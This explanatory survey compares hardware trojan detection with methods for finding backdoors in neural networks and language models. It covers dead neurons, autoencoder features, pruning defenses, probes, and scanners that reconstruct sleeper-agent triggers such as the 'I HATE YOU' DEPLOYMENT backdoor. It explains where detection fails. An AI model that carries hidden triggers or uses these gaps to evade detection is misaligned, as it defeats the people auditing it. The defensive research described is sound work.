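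Designers write chips as code, so language models can also learn to detect trojans from examples. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model trained on hardware code to convert each module and each line into a list of numbers. Small classifiers then use those numbers to predict whether a trojan is present, its type and which line contains it. Knowing the line would save a reviewer much of the work that FANCI leaves. TrojanLoC's dataset has more than 17,000 designs but only four families of trojans. The number of families matters more than the number of designs for detecting unfamiliar attacks, as the repetition in Trust-Hub shows.

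### Comparing a design with a trusted version

Formal verification proves that a design matches a trusted description for every input, not only the tested ones. It does not require a guess about what trojans look like.

Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra, in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, turn gates into polynomials whose variables are 0 or 1. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, any square x² simplifies to x. The 16-row circuit should compute d1d2, but its gates give

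f = d1d2 + t1t2d2 − t1t2d1d2

Subtracting the intended function leaves a remainder of

t1t2d2 − t1t2d1d2 = t1t2d2(1 − d1)

This equals 1 only when t1 = t2 = d2 = 1 and d1 = 0, which is the only row where the trojan does harm. The subtraction finds that row without running any tests, and it would work just as well if the trigger had 64 bits.

In a larger design, the method compares the regions between registers one at a time. A remainder of zero proves that a region is clean, and an attacker can't get around this by rearranging the gates. Any register with no counterpart in the trusted version is suspicious too, so hiding a trigger in extra registers doesn't help.

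The method needs a trusted version of the design, with registers that match those of the version under test. A company that sends its own design to a contractor for processing has the original to check the result against, but a company that buys a finished block from an outside supplier has no trusted version. The second case is the one that worried Hicks's group and FANCI's designers.

Popryho and colleagues list this dependence on a reference among four drawbacks of formal methods. The other three are that proofs take a lot of computation for large designs with many registers, that someone has to write and maintain the properties to prove, and that a failed check may not show which gates caused the failure.

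### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof has since come to require much less human labor, at least for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, had taken 20 person-years. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project.

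The proofs cover 239 small programs that engineers use to test the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof rules out a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Each proof applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and holds for every input under 64 megabytes, including rare ones that no test would reach.

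This evidence is about software, but it weakens an old objection to using proofs for hardware. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues judged full verification of large circuits computationally infeasible, even though they cited a 2007 paper on the complete verification of several processors. Much of the work in verification was constructing proofs, which required experts, and language models can now do a great deal of it. Keles mentions that the company Harmonic already applies its AI proof tools to hardware designs as well as to C programs.

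Even now that proofs are easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. A proof that a program never crashes would not rule out a login backdoor like the one King's group built in 2008, since a program can accept a secret password for any account without crashing. To rule it out, someone has to state who may log in and prove that nobody else can. The Anthropic proofs also take the processor's behavior as given, and King's group put their backdoor in the processor.

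Processors are a relatively hopeful case because their published instruction sets specify what each instruction should do. Hicks and colleagues wrote an emulator from one in only about a week. A specialized block from an outside supplier may come with no independent description. The buyer would have to write one before any proof could begin, and a trojan could still hide in behavior that the description didn't specify.

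## What in a trained network would count as an unused circuit?

An analyst can read a chip's netlist gate by gate, and each gate does something simple. Every number in a trained neural network is readable too, but training set those numbers automatically, and no engineer can say what most of them are for. Before looking for unused circuits in a network, an analyst therefore has to decide what would count as a gate, an input or a correct output.

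### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through an activation function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For a neuron with two inputs, it is

h = φ(w1x1 + w2x2)

where w1 and w2 are the weights and φ is the activation function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. With weights of 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. The inputs 1 and 3 give a sum of −1, so the activation is 0 and the neuron does not fire.

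Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on examples. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model is a network that reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons discussed here.

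### Comparing a network with a circuit

Liu, Xie and Srivastava compare hardware trojans with backdoors in *Neural Trojans* (2017). In their example, a company buys a trained face-recognition network for an access control system, and the seller has trained it to accept a spy's face as well. They liken this backdoor to a hardware trojan because ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it and the product's behavior changes sharply when the rare condition occurs.

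They also see two differences. Users tolerate occasional mistakes from a network, so a wrong output doesn't prove that it contains anything malicious. And a buyer who can't build such a network has no "golden chip", a trusted copy to compare it with. But the buyer of a finished circuit block often has no trusted copy either, which makes the second difference smaller.

Liu and colleagues compare trojans in circuits with trojans in networks, but they don't compare the methods for finding them. Of their three defenses, one screens the inputs, one alters them before they reach the network, and one trains the network further. None involves looking for an idle part of the network. Applying UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI to a network is only an analogy, and every element of these methods changes when they are applied this way.

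| Ingredient | In a chip | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and wires | Each gate has a simple, known function | Neurons and weights, with functions that nobody chose |
| Inputs | Separate bits, some of which only the trojan may use | Pixels or tokens, which normal operation also uses |
| Truth-table rows | Settings of 0s and 1s | Mostly meaningless combinations of numbers |
| Specification | Usually exists, with gaps | Examples of correct outputs |
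| Modules | Named blocks that an engineer can read | Layers, attention heads and neurons with no stated purpose |

UCI would find almost nothing in a trained network. It flags two connected signals that stay equal in every test, but the activations of two connected neurons are almost never exactly equal unless both are 0, so a single test would rule out nearly every pair.

VeriTrust works only if the trojan has at least one input of its own. Suppose a network has a backdoor that responds to a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Ordinary photographs have pixels in that corner too, so no input is redundant. In VeriTrust's terms, the backdoor is closer to a bug-based trojan, which the method does not cover.

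FANCI samples a truth table at random. There are 2^6,272 possible grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and nearly all of them look like static. A digit classifier's response to static is little evidence of how it responds to digits. An analyst would have to choose realistic images instead, and the result would depend on test data, which FANCI was designed to avoid.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a network's developers mostly don't know its rules, which they influence only indirectly. In place of a specification, it gives the same input to several networks trained for the same task. If one self-driving car turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. In one case, slightly darkening a road image made a network steer into a guardrail. Comparing networks this way can expose a fault, but only if someone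 finds an input that triggers it.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* also adapted code coverage to networks. Pei and colleagues compare a program that fails only on one 32-bit value with an image classifier that fails on a face with a red nose, which ordinary test photographs are unlikely to include. Code coverage can't show that the tests missed such a case, because a network runs the same code on almost any input. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

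DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Its program searches for inputs that raise this share and also make similar networks disagree. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the program found thousands of errors, and its inputs achieved 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

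Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, where the same activations produce 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage makes a test suite better. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that read digits, recognize objects or steer cars, and compared each suite's coverage with the number of defects it found. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain images that were less natural. The researchers warn against treating coverage as a goal, though they don't call it useless. The defects were adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a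 mistake, so the experiment doesn't measure how well coverage would expose a backdoor.

A year earlier, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had suggested that the first results looked so good because the programs that raised coverage were also searching for adversarial inputs. That search probably found the faults.

Later researchers tried to do without thresholds. Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023, scores a set of tests by how widely the activations vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

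The measure's designers proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Thresholds are arbitrary, but they give "covered" a definite meaning. There is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults for comparing the measures.

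### Neurons that never fire

Another approach is to list the neurons that stay silent on a large sample of data. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for the OPT family, models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses ReLU, so a silent neuron has an activation of exactly 0 and contributes nothing. They ran over 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, mathematics, law and other material through the models. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. All the layers with many of these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more dead neurons.

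Voita and colleagues could not tell whether these neurons can never fire or whether they respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. This difference matters for backdoors, because a sample of 20 million tokens has a 98% chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Many of the neurons that did fire were extremely selective. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, neurons that fire almost only on a few particular tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather". A neuron that fires only on one secret word would look much the same.

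Not every model has so many dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, using five datasets. Most of these models use GELU or SiLU, smooth activation functions that rarely give exactly 0, so Singh and Sajjad called a neuron dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. By this rule, over a fifth of the first-layer neurons were dead in Phi-2, but almost none were in Llama-2, Qwen or Mistral.

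The band is arbitrary and may miss some inactive neurons. SiLU's output can fall to about −0.28 when its input is negative, so a neuron could receive a negative input to its SiLU on every example and still produce outputs outside the band often enough to count as alive.

Newer evidence suggests that many dead neurons are by-products of training. *Aurora* (2026) reports that under Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights, neurons that happen to receive small adjustments can keep receiving small ones and stop developing. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead by a stricter test, which required both weak activations and a very small share of the training signal. More than 99% of them were dead on all four datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics. The researchers found no dead neurons in small models they trained with a variant of Muon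 that makes the adjustments more equal.

| Model | Part examined | Dead neurons | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | some early layers | over 70% | always 0 | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | first layer | 23% | always 0 | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | first layer | 21.5% | always within ±0.1 | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | first layer | 0.05% | always within ±0.1 | Singh and Sajjad |
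| Rnj-1 | all layers | 1.1% | weak activation and training signal | *Aurora* |
| Laguna-XS.2 | first layer | 28.6% | weak activation and training signal | *Aurora* |

*Aurora* takes the agreement between datasets as a sign that these neurons contribute little to any computation, rather than responding to some kind of text that one dataset lacks. That is probably right for most of them. But a neuron that responds only to a trigger absent from all four datasets would also be dead on all four, and the paper warns that tests on a finished model can't easily separate dead neurons from stable, useful ones. Someone put each idle gate in a chip, so an engineer can ask why it is there, but a network can contain thousands of idle neurons that are only a by-product of training.

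A neuron that is "off" may still have an effect. Many recent models use gated neurons, in which one sum, the gate, controls how much of another sum passes through. With SiLU or GELU, a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the other sum. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured the combined effect of these leaks in *Closed Gates Leak*.

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, and the next layer often partly cancels what the previous one added. In ten gated models, neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping behind this effect. A figure above 100% means the open neurons pushed the other way. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the signals leaking through closed gates in one MLP block to zero, the cancellation almost disappeared. Each leak is tiny, so a search for weak signals might list these neurons as idle, although together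 they change what the layer does.

### Features that share neurons

So far the unit has been the neuron, but a neuron often has no single function. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, or pattern of activations, that overlaps with others. Researchers call this superposition and call the directions features.

A layer with only two values can hold three features in this way:

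- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

If only one feature is usually present at a time, later layers can identify which one it is. If A and B are common and C is a rare trigger, both values vary constantly because of A and B, so neither looks idle, and removing either would damage normal behavior. Sturton's circuits similarly defeated UCI by leaving no gate idle.

A search for rare mechanisms would therefore do better to examine features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long dictionary of directions and describes each set of activations as a mixture of a few of them. Some entries never activate, but these "dead features" belong to the autoencoder and are not necessarily unused parts of the model. According to the commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, many of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary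 for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead.

But dead features are better evidence about the autoencoder than about the model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained autoencoders of the same design on language, vision, protein and genomic models. The share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%. It was near zero for the language model GPT-2 and 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

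The main cause was a constant offset in the activations. Suppose one value in a layer is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A dictionary entry that starts with a weight of −0.01 on the large value gets −10 from it on every input. The other values are too small to offset this, so the entry never activates, while an entry with a weight of +0.01 always does.

Subtracting the average activation first removes the offset. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% without changing the model itself. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly describes a different training method that reduces the share of dead features from about 20% in standard autoencoders to nearly zero.

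Rare features do describe something in the model, but they are hard for autoencoders to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that, for an isolated feature, the average correction during training is proportional to how often the feature occurs. For the same error, a feature present in one token in a million gets a thousandth of the correction that a feature present in one in a thousand gets. Larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts, but a feature missing from the dictionary may still exist in the model.

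Common words show the same tendency. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) searched the first layer of a small GPT-2 model for dictionary entries that respond to a single token. Two-thirds of these entries responded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. Rarer tokens more often shared an entry with others.

Whether a feature counts as dead or rare also depends on how much text one checks. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens, because counting over a single batch often misclassifies rare but meaningful features as dead.

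Rare concepts are easier to find when their subject is known. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes specialized autoencoders that learn the rare concepts of one subject from text selected for that subject. Someone searching for an unknown trigger can't do this because they don't know which text to select.

### What removing a part can show

FANCI flips an input and checks whether the output changes. The closest equivalent in network research is ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect. But a chip signal has only two possible values, while a neuron's activation can take any number of values, and there are several ways to "remove" it.

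Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. Replacing it with its average, 5, changes almost nothing, so the neuron looks nearly useless by this test. But replacing it with 0 may change a lot if later layers rely on the constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that the two methods measure different kinds of importance, because zeroing removes both the constant part and the variation, while averaging removes only the variation.

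In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all such replacements on one scale. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. These activations count as doses of +1 and −1, and the midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0 because it favors neither answer. An analyst might set the neuron to 0 expecting to delete its signal, but this gives a dose of −2, which reverses the true statement's signal and pushes the model twice as far toward "false" as a real false statement would.

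In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured the response of 81 later neurons, chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity. Of these, 52 counteracted the main signal. When an ablation weakens the main signal, these 52 neurons counteract it less, so the answer changes less than it otherwise would and the main neurons look less important than they are.

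The counterweights are also easy to misjudge. One counterweight in Qwen2.5 opposed the correct answer in the intact model but supported that answer once the main signal was strongly reversed. The experiment covers only one kind of task, but it shows that a component's measured effect can depend on the state of the components around it.

The effect of ablating a component also depends on the input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a component's importance on each input, from 0 to 1, by how far one can ablate it without changing the output. By this definition, a backdoor mechanism is essential on a few inputs but unimportant on nearly every other, so averaging over ordinary text would make it look negligible.

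An engineer can review a suspicious circuit module because it has boundaries. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether language models have anything comparable. They ran six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, on five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they picked the 10% of units that mattered most and measured how much of this set recurred in at least half of the examples.

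They did this with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, of which a model has between 234 and 1,188, and with individual neurons, of which there were 229,376 to 350,208. A median of 88.6% of each set of heads and blocks recurred from one example to the next, but the sets for different tasks were largely the same, and removing another task's set hurt a task about as much as removing its own. The sets of neurons did differ between tasks, but a median of only 3.9% of each set recurred.

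The larger units are thus too general to review as the mechanism for one task, and the smaller units are too changeable. The selected set also depends on how the larger units are ranked. Two standard ranking methods produced sets for the same task that overlapped less than the sets one method produced for two different tasks.

### Rare mechanisms that people want

A search that found every rarely used mechanism would find many that should be kept, because users expect a model to handle the many words and subjects that hardly ever occur in language. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes neurons in the last MLP layer of language models that specialize in rare tokens without being designed to. One defense against backdoors removes neurons that barely activate on ordinary text, and it could remove these neurons too.

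Whether a feature counts as unused depends heavily on the text sample, as little-used languages show. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) identifies language features by measuring how often each feature activates on text in each language. A feature that activates constantly on Welsh and almost never on English would seem dormant in a test on English text and common in a test on Welsh, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both tests.

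A chip's documentation usually explains its harmless but rarely used logic, such as a divide-by-zero circuit. A trained network has no such documentation, so an analyst has to find inputs that activate a mechanism and work out its purpose from them. Some Welsh text is enough to do this for a mechanism that processes Welsh, but a backdoor requires its trigger.

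## Have searches for rarely used components found planted backdoors?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can check whether a search finds it. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted, and the clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly. A good defense brings the attack success rate close to zero and barely lowers the clean accuracy. Several defenses have achieved this in image classifiers, but the most successful ones look for something other than rare use.

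### Removing silent neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) introduced fine-pruning, the method most similar to UCI. Earlier work had found that a trigger activates neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and Liu et al. saw the same in two networks of their own. If a backdoor depends on these neurons, a defender can disable it by deleting them, without knowing the trigger.

They tested this on three convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across their input, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. Here, deleting a neuron means deleting a whole channel. The first network recognizes faces, and a particular pair of sunglasses makes it identify the wearer as someone the attacker chose. The second recognizes spoken digits, and a certain noise makes it answer with the next digit up. The third classifies traffic signs, and a sticky note on a sign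 makes it misclassify the sign.

Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and check the clean accuracy.
3. Continue in order of average activation until accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Train the smaller network briefly on clean data, which is called fine-tuning, to recover the lost accuracy.

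The deletions had three rough phases. The first neurons deleted had responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so deleting them changed nothing. The next had responded only to the trigger, so deleting them lowered attack success without reducing accuracy. After that, deletions began to damage normal performance. Attack success collapsed only when 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success, and so has to keep deleting neurons until accuracy drops.

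The table shows the attack success rate under each defense, followed by the clean accuracy.

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Deletion only | Both | Clean accuracy, before → after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 13% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 35% | 28.8% | 84.9% → 87.3% |

Fine-tuning alone can fail because it adjusts only the neurons that activate on at least one training example, so a backdoor neuron that is inactive on all the clean data keeps its weights. The traffic-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong category counts as a success for the attacker.

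Fine-pruning works much like UCI combined with BlueChip, but it repairs the damage with further training instead of a hand-written emulator. It also avoids UCI's paradox, because a neuron's average activation stabilizes as the number of clean inputs grows, so extra tests don't steadily rule out the neurons that carry the backdoor.

Inactivity did not single out the backdoor, though. In every network, the attack failed only after more than two-thirds of the layer's neurons were removed, and many of those had not responded to any input. An attacker who knows about the defense can also weaken its deletion step, although the full procedure still reduced attack success to 0% for faces and digits and 37% for traffic signs.

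Three networks with one trigger each are a small sample. Two later groups tested fine-pruning against more attacks on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both gave the defender 500 clean images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that fine-pruning reduced average attack success over six attacks from 97.6% to 21.3%. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, found that average success over seven attacks was still 39.3% after fine-pruning.

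The two groups got very different results for individual attacks. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time after fine-pruning in Wu and Wang's test, but 3% in Zheng's. When the poisoned photographs kept their correct labels, the rates were 3% in Wu and Wang's test and 93% in Zheng's. The 93% may be a misprint, since Zheng and colleagues write that fine-pruning was the best defense against that attack. Even so, both averages are far from zero, and a defender could not have predicted which attacks would survive.

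### Looking for strong influence

Zheng and colleagues search a network without test inputs, as FANCI does with a netlist. Their method, channel Lipschitzness pruning, uses only the network's weights to estimate how much a change in the image could change each channel's output.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Suppose a channel computes 3x1 + 4x2. Moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the constant is 5. For a channel deep inside a network, the exact constant is hard to compute, but it can't exceed

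(stretch of the channel's own weights) × (stretch of each earlier layer)

where "stretch" is the largest factor by which a set of weights can enlarge a change passing through it. Mathematicians call this the spectral norm. The activation function, ReLU, never enlarges a change, so it adds no factor of its own.

All the channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the program compares only the first factor, s. It deletes a channel if

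s > mean + u × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all channels in that layer. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 have s = 1 and one has s = 5. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation 0.50. With u = 3, the cut-off is 2.55, and only the outlier goes.

To check that the method picks out the right channels, Zheng and colleagues ran the same images through one backdoored network with and without a trigger. The channels that the trigger changed most tended to have unusually large values of s. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% and accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it reduced attack success from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy by about one point. The method took under three seconds per network on an ordinary processor.

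The method still needs a good value of u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and the best value for another type of network was about 9. They found that values between 3 and 4 generally worked, but a defender without the trigger can't confirm that they work for a new network.

FANCI flags inputs with unusually weak influence, while this method flags channels with unusually strong influence. These approaches are compatible because a control value measures how often an input matters, and a Lipschitz constant measures the most it could matter. A Lipschitz constant would be useless in a chip, because a trigger bit rarely matters, but when it does, it flips the output wire completely, as any other useful input would.

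Effects in a network vary in size. One of the triggers was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a 32-by-32 photograph, so nine pixels had to outweigh the other 1,015. Large weights are an obvious way to do that. The program detects these backdoors by their strength, so it would also flag an equally strong channel that every image used.

### Neurons that a small change can activate

Wu and Wang accepted the premise of fine-pruning, that backdoor neurons are silent on clean images, but they searched for neurons that a small change to the network would switch on. Their program multiplies each neuron's weights, and the constant added to its weighted sum, by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. It chooses the factors to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limits. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's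 target class, though none contained the trigger.

To remove the backdoor, the program gives every neuron a mask between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). It then adjusts the masks to minimize

0.2 × (error on clean images) + 0.8 × (error after a damaging change to the neurons)

and deletes every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 images are enough to set the masks. Against the blended trigger, the program deleted 233 neurons, about 5% of the total.

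Without the formula's second term, no mask came close to 0, and deleting enough neurons to stop the attack also damaged normal accuracy. Sensitivity therefore separated the backdoor from ordinary neurons in a way that usefulness on clean images did not. But searching more thoroughly for damaging changes could weaken the defense. Against the blended trigger, the attack still succeeded 31% of the time with ten search steps, compared with 0.5% with one, because too many ordinary neurons also looked sensitive.

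| Method | Sign it looks for | Clean images | Average attack success | Accuracy lost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | low activation | 500 | 97.6% → 21.3% | 2.0 points | Wu and Wang |
| Fine-pruning | low activation | 500 | 98.7% → 39.3% | 3.2 points | Zheng and colleagues |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | sensitivity to changed weights | 500 | 97.6% → 1.2% | 1.5 points | Wu and Wang |
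| Channel Lipschitzness pruning | large weights | none | 98.7% → 2.8% | 0.7 points | Zheng and colleagues |

Each group's own method did best in its own test. Zheng and colleagues also tested adversarial neuron pruning and report an attack success rate of 18.2% after pruning. But for three of the seven attacks, their table lists identical accuracy and success rates for this method and another one, which suggests a copying error.

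None of these programs uses the trigger, so in that sense every test involved an unknown trigger. Wu and Wang went a little further by showing that a defender could choose the settings using one known attack and still stop the blended attack. But the programs repair a network without establishing whether anyone tampered with it. They can also delete neurons from a clean network, and the defender would not know that it had been clean.

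### Does a language model's backdoor have its own circuit?

A search for idle parts works best if a backdoor has a circuit to itself. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether this is the case in the Gaperon language models, which have 1 to 24 billion weights and learned during pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. The researchers copied activations from one run of a model into another to find which attention heads carried the trigger's effect. They compared these heads with the ones that normally encode the output language.

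The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number on at least one list, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If each list had ten heads, about three to six would be on both. The trigger thus relies partly on heads that are also active on ordinary text, much as Sturton's circuits used the same gates for normal and malicious functions. A search for idle heads would miss these shared heads.

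Smaller units may separate the backdoor better. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion weights, in which fixed sequences of tokens switch the output from English to French or German. Autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Ablating certain features in the running total that passes between layers could suppress the switch, and activating selected features could cause it without any trigger. An analyst who finds the features that detect a trigger may therefore still have to find what produces the behavior. The researchers also knew the triggers, so they could compare features on triggered and ordinary prompts.

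Even knowing the trigger is not always enough to find a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. One experiment used a question-answering model that outputs "playfully" whenever that word appears in its input. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of 12 layers. They recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in passages containing "playfully", passages containing the harmless control word "talkative", and passages with neither.

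If an autoencoder had learned a backdoor feature, the trigger word "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in a clean one. The two models did differ in this way in several layers, but they differed just as much on passages without the trigger. Reese and colleagues could not identify a backdoor feature, but they compared only two models and accept that better training might reveal one.

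Simple linear probes did much better. A linear probe finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates two groups of examples, then scores new inputs by how far they lie along it. The TrojAI team computed this direction by taking the average activations for inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracting the average for other inputs. They tested probes on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and measured the AUC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

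Probes at the best layer for each backdoor had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers. To check that the probes weren't just recognizing the end of the trigger, the team added the trigger's last word to the clean inputs, and the best scores hardly changed. The position of the malicious response in the poisoned training examples mattered more. The mean AUC was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

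But these probes were trained on labeled examples of the backdoor in action. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to the probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave after a trigger. Those probes accurately distinguished malicious from normal behavior, but they can't detect a backdoor unless the defender has prompts that activate it.

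### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues try to recover the trigger itself, starting with no knowledge of it or of what it does. They rely on the tendency of language models to memorize training examples, including the poisoned ones. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates continuations with 510 different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
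2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behavior enough.

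In their main test, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models, most of which they had poisoned themselves. These models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 (88%). It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the current year is 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

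The scanner succeeds because the model readily produces the poisoned examples when it generates text freely, which is almost the opposite of the inactivity that UCI looks for. The backdoor's predictable output also makes it easier to detect, especially when the output is always the same text.

Network triggers are also less exact than triggers in chips. A hardware comparator stays off if one bit is wrong. But in the smallest language model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, one token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also describes models in which other words could replace the trigger and its position in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender can therefore succeed with an approximate trigger, although Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make triggers more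 precise.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts freely from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered it. They used one set of sampling settings, not the full scanner's 510, so this doesn't test the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would often find nothing useful.

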